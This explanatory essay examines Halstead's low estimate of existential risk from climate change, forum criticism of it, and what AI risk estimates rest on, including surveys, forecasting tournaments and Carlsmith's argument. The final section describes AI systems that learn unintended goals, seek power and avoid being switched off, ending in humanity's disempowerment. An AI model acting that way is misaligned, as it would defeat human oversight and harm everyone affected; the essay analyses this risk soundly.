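# Halstead's low estimate of existential risk from climate change, and whether AI risk estimates get the same scrutiny

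## What did Halstead conclude about climate change, and how?

In August 2022 the researcher John Halstead published *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a 437-page assessment of whether global warming could end human civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. Halstead put the chance at around 1 in 100,000. The work drew attention beyond climate circles because people began comparing this figure with estimates of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), which are often thousands of times higher. They did so on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the online discussion site of a movement concerned with doing the most good from limited resources. Detailed examination had lowered the estimated risk from climate change, and they wondered whether it would also lower the estimates for AI.

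Halstead began the report in 2021 as research for *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The book's *Supplementary Materials* page lists the report alongside professional forecasters' answers to 22 questions about long-term climate risk.

In the report, Halstead wants to know where one more person's time or money would do the most good, given what everyone else already spends. A huge problem can still rank low on that test if governments and donors have already put a great deal into it.

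An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, name extinction and a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. A disaster can be enormous without being existential. Halstead thinks one extreme climate scenario could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people, but he still expects civilisation to survive it. His low estimate of existential risk therefore doesn't rule out very bad outcomes.

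Halstead set out to revise an estimate by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and about 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with those of humanity. Both figures were considered judgements made without a model. Halstead, who had done some of the research for the book's climate section, thinks the climate figure rests largely on the possibility that burning fossil fuels could make the whole planet uninhabitable. He argues that the risk of this happening is several orders of magnitude lower. His figures for this risk cover all future time, while Ord's covers one century, so the reduction is larger than it appears.

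### Emissions and warming

Halstead first estimates how much carbon people will emit, then how much that will warm the planet, and finally what effects the warming will have. Most of the reduction in the risk estimate comes from the emissions step.

Climate scientists label emissions scenarios by the extra heating, in watts per square metre, that each would bring by 2100. RCP8.5 (a "Representative Concentration Pathway") is the extreme one, and many people used to treat it, or the milder RCP6, as the likely result of current policy. Halstead argues that RCP4.5 had become the most likely by 2022 and that policy would probably tighten further. His most striking evidence is that solar costs fell 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, while none of 2,905 model projections for that period had them falling by more than 6% a year. RCP8.5 also requires an odd combination of conditions, in which average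 income reaches $140,000 per person while people burn far more coal than now and make little progress on clean energy. Halstead puts the probability of RCP8.5 closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 100.

The supply of carbon also sets a limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a figure of about 12 trillion tonnes of carbon in fossil fuel resources, nearly all of it coal. Much of that coal lies in narrow seams more than a kilometre down. Extracting it would probably mean burning it underground and piping up the gas, a technique that has failed commercially for over a century. Estimates of how much carbon is recoverable range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes, compared with roughly 0.46 trillion burned since 1750. Halstead uses 3 trillion as the worst case, though he admits he does not have "a great deal of confidence" in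 the estimates.

On RCP4.5, the most likely warming by 2100 is about 2.7ºC above pre-industrial temperatures, with a 1 in 20 chance of more than 3.5ºC. (The executive summary gives 4ºC instead of 3.5ºC.) Halstead puts the chance of 6ºC well below 1%, whereas the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put it at 11% in 2015. Part of the drop comes from lower emissions, and the rest from better knowledge of climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide (CO2). In its latest assessment, the IPCC combined several partly independent kinds of evidence, including the temperature record, the physics of feedbacks and ancient climates, and judged very high sensitivity much less likely than before.

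Burning all 3 trillion tonnes would most likely cause 7ºC of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.6ºC. Halstead concedes that there is also less evidence about warming this extreme. The main study of climate sensitivity covers CO2 levels up to about 1,100 parts per million (ppm), but his worst case reaches 1,600 ppm.

### What the heat would do

Warming cuts crop yields, but farming keeps improving. From the studies he reviews, Halstead concludes that the average person will have more to eat than today even with 4ºC of warming. Even with 10ºC, major food regions would stay below the temperatures that kill crops, and it would take more than 20ºC to destroy production there entirely.

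The economic literature is more divided. Economists who add up damage sector by sector estimate that 4ºC of warming would reduce world output by around 5%. Others, who infer the damage from past links between temperature and output, estimate losses of up to 25%. Halstead trusts the sector-by-sector work more, though it leaves out tipping points and war. He expects average incomes to rise several hundred per cent this century in any case. But he expects the harm to fall mainly on poor countries near the equator, some of which may end up worse off than they are now.

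MacAskill's book makes a similar argument about extreme heat. In a passage that appears in Schliesser (2022), *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, MacAskill grants that most research stops short of five degrees of warming and that nobody knows what a world seven degrees warmer would be like. He still finds it hard to see how even seven to ten degrees could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. This argument relies on not having found a mechanism, so its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

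Such a mechanism might involve a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change in the climate feeds on itself. The one that worries Halstead most involves clouds. In a 2019 simulation by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, low clouds that reflect sunlight break up once CO2 passes about 1,200 ppm, which adds 8ºC to the 5ºC of warming already reached by then. Scientists disagree about whether this would happen. CO2 was at 415 ppm when Halstead wrote, and he puts the chance of reaching 1,200 ppm before 2100 below 0.1%. He also worries about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents whose collapse would probably weaken the monsoons of India and West Africa. Estimates from models put the chance of collapse at 1 to 5% with 4ºC of warming, and are probably too low. He thinks a collapse would be dire for places that depend on the monsoons, but that farming would remain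 viable globally.

None of this would make the planet uninhabitable, so Halstead also looks at two more extreme states that would. In a "moist greenhouse", the average surface temperature reaches about 67ºC, against 15ºC today, and the oceans slowly escape to space. In a "runaway greenhouse", the oceans evaporate altogether. Burning all 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would bring CO2 to about 1,600 ppm. The lowest credible threshold Halstead finds for a runaway greenhouse is around 3,300 ppm, and the modellers who produced it said they used "the most alarmist assumptions possible". Other studies put the threshold at 10,000 ppm, 30,000 ppm or higher. One team found a moist greenhouse at 1,500 ppm, but they modelled a planet covered entirely by an ocean only 50 metres deep. The equivalent for the real Earth is about 4,400 ppm.

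Evidence from past climates supports the same conclusion. During the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, 56 million years ago, the Earth was about 17ºC warmer than in pre-industrial times and CO2 exceeded 2,000 ppm. In the mid-Cretaceous it was some 20ºC warmer. Neither period ended in a runaway or in ecological disaster. Earlier warm spells did coincide with mass extinctions, which Halstead links to conditions specific to the time of the supercontinent Pangaea. But according to his own table, the Paleocene-Eocene warming proceeded at about 0.05ºC a century, some thirty times slower than warming on current policy. The ancient record is still good evidence against a runaway, which depends on how hot the planet gets rather than how fast it warms. It is much weaker evidence about human society, which depends on agriculture in a way that Eocene mammals did not.

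### The direct risk

By "direct risk" Halstead means harm whose immediate cause is not people harming people, such as heat deaths or crop failure. He estimates it in several ways. The simplest multiplies two probabilities:

1/500,000 × 1/6 = 1/3,000,000

The 1 in 500,000 is Halstead's estimate of the chance that people ever burn all the recoverable fossil fuel, and the 1 in 6 is the chance that doing so warms the planet by more than about 9.6ºC. Multiplying them gives the probability of extinction only if everyone would die at that temperature. Halstead does not think they would, because people at high latitudes could still work outdoors and grow food, but he treats 10ºC of warming as fatal to everyone to err on the side of pessimism. He takes that threshold from Weitzman, who offered it as a threat to civilisation and not necessarily the end of the species.

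Another version of the estimate uses the runaway greenhouse. One researcher told Halstead that burning all fossil fuels would carry a 10% chance of a moist or runaway greenhouse. Halstead thought this too high but used it anyway, and got a risk of 1 in 5 million. The cloud tipping point gives the largest estimate. Halstead puts the chance of ever passing 1,200 ppm at about 1 in 100,000, gives a 50% chance that the cloud effect is real, and assumes that it would kill everyone, which makes the risk 1 in 200,000. This is why he says he struggles to get the direct risk above 1 in 100,000.

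All these results depend on one small model of "indefinitely stalled decarbonisation", a world where clean technology stalls and people keep burning fossil fuels for about 400 years. Halstead says the model's most disputable input is the 1 in 1,000 chance of burning them all if technology stagnates. One reviewer preferred 1 in 100, which would raise the estimate from 1 in 3 million to 1 in 300,000. That is still tiny, but a tenfold change from one person's judgement is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

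A bigger gap is his treatment of a second way to burn all the fuel, an AI-driven explosion in economic growth. Halstead thinks there is "a decent chance" of such an explosion this century. He calls the chance that it would lead to civilisation-destroying warming slim, but doesn't give a number. He reasons, sensibly enough, that such an advanced world would probably have cheap clean energy and would face far worse dangers than the climate. But the chance would have to be very slim to stay below 1 in 500,000, the figure he uses for the chance of burning all the fuel. Suppose, for illustration, that the explosion has a 1 in 10 chance of happening and, if it happens, a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading people to burn everything. That route alone would add 1 in 100,000 to the chance of burning all the fuel, five times his figure.

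### The indirect risk

"Indirect risk" is harm that people do to each other but that climate change ultimately causes. Halstead concentrates on war between great powers, because they hold the most destructive weapons and have the most power to alter humanity's course. He thinks the most likely path starts with damage to farming, which contributes to civil conflict, which makes war between states more likely. The size of the risk depends on how likely such wars are without climate change, how much climate change adds to that probability, and how likely a war would be to end in existential catastrophe.

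Halstead takes his background odds of war from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. In August 2022 its users gave a 16% chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, 20% for India and China by the same date, and 25% for the United States and Russia before 2050. Halstead finds almost no role for climate in the American cases, because Taiwan's status and the expansion of NATO have little to do with it.

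India and Pakistan are the harder case. Around 40% of workers in each country are in agriculture, both countries will suffer badly from heat, and they already have a border dispute and nuclear weapons. Estimates of the economic damage vary widely. In the studies Halstead prefers, 4ºC of warming leaves India's income per head in 2100 between 8% and 15% lower than it would be without climate change. In the most pessimistic study he considers, it is 80% lower, but even then Indians would be more than three times as rich as today. He concludes that climate is a small factor compared with the others, partly because 4ºC is itself unlikely and partly because the link from economic trouble to war between states looks weak.

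Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. But the estimate changes easily with the assumptions. He cites a chance of about 1 in 3 of a great-power conflict before 2100. Suppose that climate change accounts for 1% of that danger, and that one such war in thirty would end in existential catastrophe. Those two inputs are invented, but nothing in the literature would show them to be absurd. They give a risk of 1 in 9,000, about 11 times his best guess.

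Summaries often confuse the direct and indirect figures because 1 in 100,000 appears in both. Halstead's calculations put the direct risk of extinction below 1 in 100,000. For indirect risk, 1 in 100,000 is Halstead's central guess for existential catastrophe of any kind, and the upper end is 1 in 1,000, which matches Ord's earlier estimate for climate change.

Halstead warns that models like his war model can cause "false precision and anchor readers", and that there is essentially no literature on many of the questions involved. He defends giving numbers because people who refuse to give them still make judgements about what matters, and numbers let others see exactly where they disagree.

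Halstead still calls climate change "one of the most important problems in the world" and does not present his result as a reason to relax about it. He had earlier helped set up a fund for climate charities. He gives engineered viruses, advanced AI and nuclear war higher priority for additional money and work, largely because society already spends about $1 trillion a year on climate and very little on those risks. He wants them to get comparable attention, without reducing the attention paid to climate change.

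## How well has the climate estimate itself stood up?

When Halstead posted a summary of *Climate Change & Longtermism* on the EA Forum in August 2022, readers argued at length in the comments, mostly about method. One commenter looked through the first 60 or so replies and found almost none that engaged with a technical claim. Some technical criticism came later, and the arguments about method turned out to matter too.

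### Cascading risks

The most persistent critic, who signed himself Gideon, was a research fellow at the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative that summer. He objected that Halstead had left out cascading risk, in which one failure sets off others across connected systems and the total harm far exceeds that of the first shock. He also named three papers on climate catastrophe that Halstead hadn't cited: Beard et al. (2021), Richards et al. (2021) and Kemp et al. (2022), known as *Climate Endgame*. A.C. Skraeling, a pseudonymous commenter, agreed and thought a book-length work had room for a few pages on the subject.

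Halstead replied that he had read the papers and answered many of their arguments without naming them. *Climate Endgame* had come out only two weeks before his report. He also thought that *Climate Endgame* contained errors. It said that faster economic growth could make RCP8.5, the extreme emissions scenario, 35% more likely, but the study it cited had found a greater than 35% probability of exceeding that scenario. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't excuse the missing citations, because readers can't tell which of Halstead's arguments answers which paper.

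Halstead's main defence was that every harm from climate change is either direct or indirect, so anyone who has assessed both has assessed everything. Skraeling answered that you could just as well sort risks by whether their names have an odd or an even number of letters. Halstead accepted the comparison, replying that someone who correctly assessed both the odd-lettered and the even-lettered viruses would have assessed all viruses. The logic is right, but it guarantees only that every risk belongs to a category, and a person can still miss risks within each one. Halstead's figure for indirect risk comes almost entirely from war between great powers. When Gideon asked why, Halstead called war the most obvious candidate and asked what else could be comparably important.

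He asked more than once for a concrete pathway, and Gideon eventually wrote one. In it, countries come to depend on fragile defences against climate damage, while farming concentrates in the few regions that still do well. A disaster hits one of these weak points. Repairs take money needed elsewhere, unrest spreads and a mid-sized economy collapses. By then climate change has also increased the number of people who want to kill everyone, and an engineered pandemic kills 1% of the world's population during a severe drought. Mid-sized powers fight over water and draw in larger ones. Famine brings down the Indian government, and a major economy defaults on its debts. China, also short of water, cuts off the Brahmaputra river, and a tactical nuclear weapon goes off. There is no global nuclear war, but markets collapse and nobody can afford to maintain the defences.

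Gideon wrote that he hadn't taken the story all the way to collapse or extinction, and that Halstead could probably continue it himself. But they disagree about that last step. Halstead accepts that climate change can contribute to hunger, unrest and war. He doubts that these would end in extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, and the scenario includes no mechanism for either. Its deadliest events, the pandemic and the nuclear weapon, also come from other risks, so climate change would be only partly to blame.

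Gideon's better point is that he could have written thousands of such scenarios. Even if each is very unlikely, their combined probability might not be small, and Halstead couldn't show that it is small by refuting them one at a time.

They took this up again in November, after Gideon posted *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, which criticises treating AI, pandemics and nuclear war as nearly separate hazards and asking which is biggest. Halstead objected that if climate change carried a cascading risk of between 0.01% and 1%, then so should badly priced water, poor monetary policy and antimicrobial resistance, and together they would make doom almost certain. He also asked why the weather disasters of the 1920s or of 1980 hadn't set off a cascade, when the world was poorer and less able to adapt. Gideon replied that today's tightly connected economy is too recent for its record to be much evidence,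 and that a cascade with a 5% chance per century would probably not have happened yet. His arithmetic is right. A few decades without a cascade are good evidence that cascades aren't frequent, but they can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century from one of 1 in 100,000.

Gideon also asked whether a hotter climate might stop survivors from rebuilding civilisation after a pandemic or a nuclear war. Halstead agrees that extreme warming would make this harder. He thinks the warming now expected would make little difference, because economists put the cost of 4ºC at about 5% of world output. That figure is a poor guide here, because it applies to a rich world with trade and modern farming, and the survivors would have lost much of both. Of all the criticisms in the thread, this one is the most likely to raise the existential estimate, though neither man put a number on it.

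### What the reviewers checked

Halstead named 19 reviewers, including professors of climate science, specialists in conflict and food, and staff of EA organisations. Most read the parts closest to their own field. Halstead paid the ones from outside the EA movement, and he says he accepted the vast majority of the changes they proposed. The main disagreement he recalled was with Keith Wiebe of the International Food Policy Research Institute, who disputed some of his claims about farming under extreme warming.

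Gideon asked Halstead to publish the reviewers' comments, as the IPCC does. Halstead said he had already asked a couple of the reviewers for permission and heard nothing back, but would ask again. Gideon later asked for an update and apparently did not get one.

Peter Watson, a climate scientist at the University of Bristol and one of the 19, said in the thread that he had checked the passages he was given much as he would check a journal article. He thought Halstead had captured certain aspects of the physical science well, but he couldn't vouch for the rest as an expert and said he "didn't myself really review the methodology". He felt he was helping to improve the work more than commenting on its quality. He also noted that Halstead had decided on publication himself, where a journal would have had a separate editor, and Halstead confirmed this. The review is therefore a good reason to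 trust the passages on physical climate science, but a much weaker reason to trust the final probability, which falls outside any one reviewer's expertise.

Skraeling also complained that Halstead relied on the IPCC even though it tones down its conclusions for political reasons. A climate scientist in the thread had seen no strong evidence of this, and knew of a case where IPCC authors had given too much weight to predictions of large changes in sea ice. But the scientist agreed that the IPCC doesn't say enough about unlikely, high-impact outcomes, which matter most for an estimate of existential risk.

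### Errors in the physics

One commenter found a mistake in Halstead's treatment of the moist greenhouse. Halstead had described 67ºC as the threshold, but this is roughly where the climate would settle after crossing it. According to the commenter, the point of no return could come much earlier, perhaps after only 10ºC of warming, with the rest following within decades. The commenter thought this justified Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000. Halstead replied that someone else had raised problems with the same passage and that he needed to revise it, but he still thought Ord's figure was too high.

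The concession has a limited effect on Halstead's estimate. He puts the chance of ever burning all the recoverable fossil fuel at 1 in 500,000. Even if he is wrong about the effects and burning it all would certainly kill everyone, the risk by that route would still be only 1 in 500,000.

By the same arithmetic, a dispute about food makes little difference to Halstead's direct estimate, which already counts 10ºC of warming as fatal to everyone. Richards et al. (2023) estimated that warming of 8 to 12ºC would cause about 6 billion deaths from starvation by 2100. An EA Forum comment, *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming*, calls this a huge overestimate, mainly because the study holds the area of cropland constant.

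A chain of tipping points would be more serious, because it might not need extreme emissions. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, a book chapter, cites early findings which suggest that radical changes in ecosystems often happen in a domino effect, and notes that researchers have begun to write of a "tipping cascade" in the climate. If 3ºC of warming could start a sequence that ended at 10ºC, the low odds of burning all the fossil fuel would no longer keep the risk estimate low. Halstead's evidence from models and ancient climates counts against runaway warming, but it is weaker evidence against a sequence that stops at 10ºC.

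A commenter called Noah made some smaller corrections. Halstead had put the carbon in permafrost at about 1 trillion tonnes, but that was his source's figure for only the top three metres of soil. Noah's total, including the deeper layers, was between 1.7 and 2 trillion tonnes. Noah also thought Halstead had said too little about a sudden release of methane and about the melting of Greenland. These points affect how much warming and flooding to expect, but would affect the existential risk estimate only if the release were both very large and very fast.

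### The deleted model

In 2022 Gideon couldn't open Halstead's spreadsheet on indirect risk, and Halstead then shared it. Another reader later found that two spreadsheets, one for existential risk and one for fossil fuel use, had been deleted. In 2025 a reader who wanted to check the figure of 1 in 100,000 asked the Forethought Institute for a backup and learned that it didn't have one. This reader suspected that Halstead's uncertainty ranges were too narrow, but had no way to find out.

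The text of the report is still online and gives the factors behind the simplest direct estimate, so anyone can redo that multiplication. The indirect estimate is harder to check because it rests on Halstead's model of war, which seems to be among the deleted files. Without the model, readers can't change one input and see how the answer changes. This loss matters because Halstead used numbers so that others could see exactly where they disagreed.

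### How low can an estimate go?

One commenter on the forum LessWrong accepted that the risk was below 1%, since otherwise climate models would show a noticeable chance of extinction. But the commenter didn't think such reasoning could make anyone more than 99.9% confident, because the models' assumptions might fail in extreme conditions. The commenter found Halstead's implied figure for runaway warming, below 0.001%, especially hard to justify.

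The objection can be put as a sum. If *e* is the chance that an analysis contains a serious error, and *q* is the risk of catastrophe if it does, then the total risk is at least

*e* × *q*

however small the analysis makes the risk look. With a 1 in 10 chance of serious error and a 1 in 100 risk in that case, the total is at least 1 in 1,000. To keep it below 1 in 100,000 with the same chance of error, *q* would have to be below 1 in 10,000. So a person needs a reason for thinking that the risk would be low even if the main analysis were wrong.

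The record of ancient climates gives Halstead such a reason for a runaway greenhouse, and that record doesn't depend on his emissions forecasts. He has nothing comparable for war and social collapse. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that even 10,000 survivors in a few enclaves could avert extinction, but was still only 99.9% to 99.99% confident that extinction would be avoided. The remaining risk is 10 to 100 times Halstead's best guess, though still within his upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for indirect risk. On the evidence in his report, 1 in 10,000 is about as easy to defend as 1 in 100,000.

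### Evidence since 2022

Halstead's central forecast of warming has held up. In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme projected about 2.8ºC of warming this century on current policies, close to his forecast of 2.7ºC. His expectation that policy would keep tightening looks less certain. He had pointed to the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, but in July 2025 Congress cut back many of its tax credits for clean energy. A slower transition means more expected harm, but it would take a far bigger reversal to make burning all the recoverable coal likely.

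Research on the Atlantic overturning circulation could change the estimate more. Halstead reported a 1 to 5% chance that the circulation would collapse at 4ºC of warming, and thought that figure was too low. In 2025 a team led by Sybren Drijfhout examined climate simulations that run well past 2100. The circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions and in 37% of those with intermediate emissions, which is roughly the path the world is on. These percentages are shares of model runs and can't be read as probabilities. The same year, a team led by Jonathan Baker tested 34 models under extreme conditions, and the circulation weakened but survived in all of them.

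If Drijfhout's team is closer to the truth, expected harm is much higher, especially for people who depend on the monsoons. The existential risk estimate could also rise because of the risk of war. Halstead discounted the danger of climate-driven conflict between India and its neighbours partly because 4ºC of warming is unlikely, but a collapse at intermediate emissions could happen with less warming than that.

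The evidence on economic damage has moved in both directions. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues estimated in *Nature* that climate change had already committed the world to incomes 19% lower by mid-century than they would otherwise be. Other economists traced part of the result to faulty data from Uzbekistan. The corrected estimate was 17%, with wider uncertainty, and *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. Two months later Carbon Tracker (2026), a financial think tank, argued that the economic models used by governments and investors increasingly understate physical climate risk. Its website also carries the accusation that journals published influential papers on climate damage only because the referees were all economists, with no climate scientists among them. Halstead relies on models of this general kind for his figure of 5%, so the criticism applies to him too. But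 given the growth he expects this century, the average person would still be richer than today even if climate change made incomes a fifth or a quarter lower than they would otherwise be, though the harm would be enormous.

Such estimates mostly stop at 2100, which a commenter called Karthik thought odd in a work about the long-term future. Halstead answered that a collapse before 2100 would matter in the long term too, and that nobody could build a useful model running a million years ahead, though Karthik had asked for only about 500 years. Another commenter added that if the world economy grew 3% a year, it would reach about a quadrillion dollars by 2100, enough to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale. A third pointed out that this assumes nothing else goes badly wrong first, such as a major pandemic, which might leave people with the warming but without the money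 to undo it.

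## What do estimates of existential risk from AI rest on?

Halstead's summary of *Climate Change & Longtermism* covers AI in one bullet point of three sentences. The first two are about when powerful AI will arrive. Forecasters on Metaculus expected systems better than humans at all relevant tasks in 2042. A model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a date of 2040 for "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Only the last sentence is about danger, and it cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers whose median answers, Halstead writes, implied around a 4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by the end of the century.

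AI could arrive in 2040 and do no lasting harm, so an arrival date isn't a risk estimate. For engineered pandemics, Halstead cites forecasts of deaths, including a 0.7% chance that synthetic biology kills more than 95% of the world's people before 2100. For AI, the 4% is the only figure in the list that can be compared with his climate estimate.

In the comments, Gideon asked why Halstead assumed that most existential risk comes from AI, biotechnology and unforeseen technologies. Halstead replied that his view was similar to Toby Ord's and, he supposed, to that of the rest of the EA community. Making that case was not the main goal of *Climate Change & Longtermism*, and he wrote, "I largely take it as given."

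That is a reasonable limit for a report about climate, but the climate figure partly depends on the assumption. In Halstead's model of indirect risk, a war between great powers becomes existential mostly through AI, engineered pathogens and weapons not yet invented. He cites Ord's breakdown, in which AI accounts for 10 percentage points of the coming century's risk and nuclear war for 0.1. Anyone who thinks Ord's AI figure is far too high should therefore lower part of Halstead's climate estimate.

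### Where the 4% comes from

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied. One question asked about the long-run effect on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a probability for each of five outcomes on a scale from good to bad. The median probability for the worst, "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)", was 5%.

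Halstead shows no working for how 5% became 4%. The likeliest explanation is that someone multiplied it by the chance of such machines arriving before 2100. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years, so a figure of about 80% by 2100 is plausible:

5% × 80% = 4%

If so, the calculation has some weaknesses. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and the question was about the long run, so some of the harm might come after 2100. The 5% is a median from one question, while the arrival forecast is an average from another. The people who expect AI soonest may also be the most worried about it, and multiplying two group figures doesn't account for any such link.

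The arrival dates in Halstead's list also have problems. One commenter asked how he got "better than humans at all relevant tasks" from the Metaculus question, whose terms didn't include that requirement. Halstead answered that he thought this was what artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant, agreed that this wasn't explicit in the question, and offered to change the wording. The commenter expected forecasters to pay close attention to the exact terms. Metaculus's main question on general AI uses a checklist that includes a long conversation test and assembling a model car, and a system could pass it and still be worse than people at many other tasks. Cotra's 2040 was the date by which she personally thought transformative AI was as likely as not, but Halstead describes it as the most likely date according to her model.

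Forecasts of AGI have since moved to earlier dates. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, taken before a summit on the subject, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

This changes the 4% only slightly. If powerful AI were certain to arrive before 2100, the same multiplication would give 5%. An early arrival could make things worse by leaving less time to prepare, but a larger change in the estimate has to come from the other factor, the chance that such AI turns out disastrously.

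### Asking researchers

Later surveys asked about extinction more directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted responded, 2,778 in total. Different respondents saw different versions of the extinction question.

Respondents to one version estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A version limited to the next 100 years had the same median and a mean of 14.4%. In a version where the cause was human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.

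The means are much higher because a minority of respondents gave very large probabilities. Half of those who saw the first version answered 5% or less, so it would be misleading to quote the mean as what "the average researcher" believes.

The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, yet the question about it got a higher median than the question about extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, so it's unlikely that one version reached a more pessimistic group. The same reversal appeared in 2022, when only 149 and 162 people answered the two questions. Rounding may partly explain it, since answers bunch at round numbers and a few people choosing 10% over 5% can double the median. Naming a particular way for things to go wrong may also make it easier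 to imagine.

Wording had an even larger effect on answers to the questions about dates. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines could fully take over every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though the two achievements are nearly the same. Among those asked about tasks, people who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

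Survey answers are private guesses, but they show that worry about extinction isn't confined to a fringe. The share of respondents who put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the version of the question. Even among the 68.3% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. People with strong views may be more likely to answer surveys. In the 2016 round, the organisers left the topic out of the invitation and found only small differences in seniority, citations and background between those who replied and those who didn't, but they couldn't compare the two groups' opinions about AI.

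The median doesn't show that the risk is 5%, because respondents gave a number without having to say how the catastrophe would happen, and nobody could check their reasoning. Their expertise is also in building AI, which Grace and colleagues distinguish from expertise in forecasting it. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' combined forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task jumped from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. That jump doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger, but it is a reason not to treat their guesses as measurements.

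Some of the respondents also had doubts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Another critic quoted there wanted a careful risk analysis instead of questions about how much to worry. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defended it by saying that it is important to know where most researchers stand. Both she and van Erven can be right, since a poll can show what researchers believe without giving anyone else a reason to believe it.

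Survey estimates depend as much on who answers as on what they are asked. The 59 people surveyed before the summit in February 2026 put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Some of them have studied the problem for years, which is a reason to listen to them. But most people who attend such a summit were worried to begin with, and we can't tell from the answers how much the estimates reflect study and how much they reflect selection.

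### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters with a good record might do better than experts in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting events over months or a few years, and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and read other teams' arguments. They could win prizes for persuading people as well as for accuracy.

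The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Both groups' forecasts barely changed after months of debate.

One explanation is that the superforecasters doubted that AI would change much. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an online explainer, they gave only a 3.75% chance that AI would bring a year of at least 15% economic growth by 2070. Suppose that nearly all the danger comes from AI that powerful. Dividing their 0.38% risk estimate by 3.75% then gives a risk of about 1 in 10 if it arrives. The implied figure is actually lower, because such AI could also arrive between 2070 and 2100. Still, the superforecasters'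 estimate may be low more because they expected slow progress than because they were confident that people could handle powerful AI safely.

By 2025, enough of the short-term questions had been resolved for the institute to check both groups' forecasts. Both had badly underestimated AI. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%.

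Neither group was clearly more accurate across all the questions whose answers are known, on AI and other subjects. People who did well on the short-term questions also didn't tend to give higher or lower estimates of existential risk than others. So this check weakens one reason for the 0.38% estimate, the expectation that AI would improve slowly, without showing that 3% is right. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics contests could still be right that governments and companies would stop a dangerous system in time. A tournament also can't score a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be alive to score it if it came true.

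### Carlsmith's argument

The closest counterpart to Halstead's work is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021 while at Open Philanthropy. It describes the mechanism that van Erven found missing from the survey. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how they would benefit from gaining power over people.

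Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them, and the system may learn an objective that matches theirs in training but differs elsewhere. The worry is that a capable enough system might then seek power that no one meant it to have, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

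| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
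| 5. This grows until humanity as a whole permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

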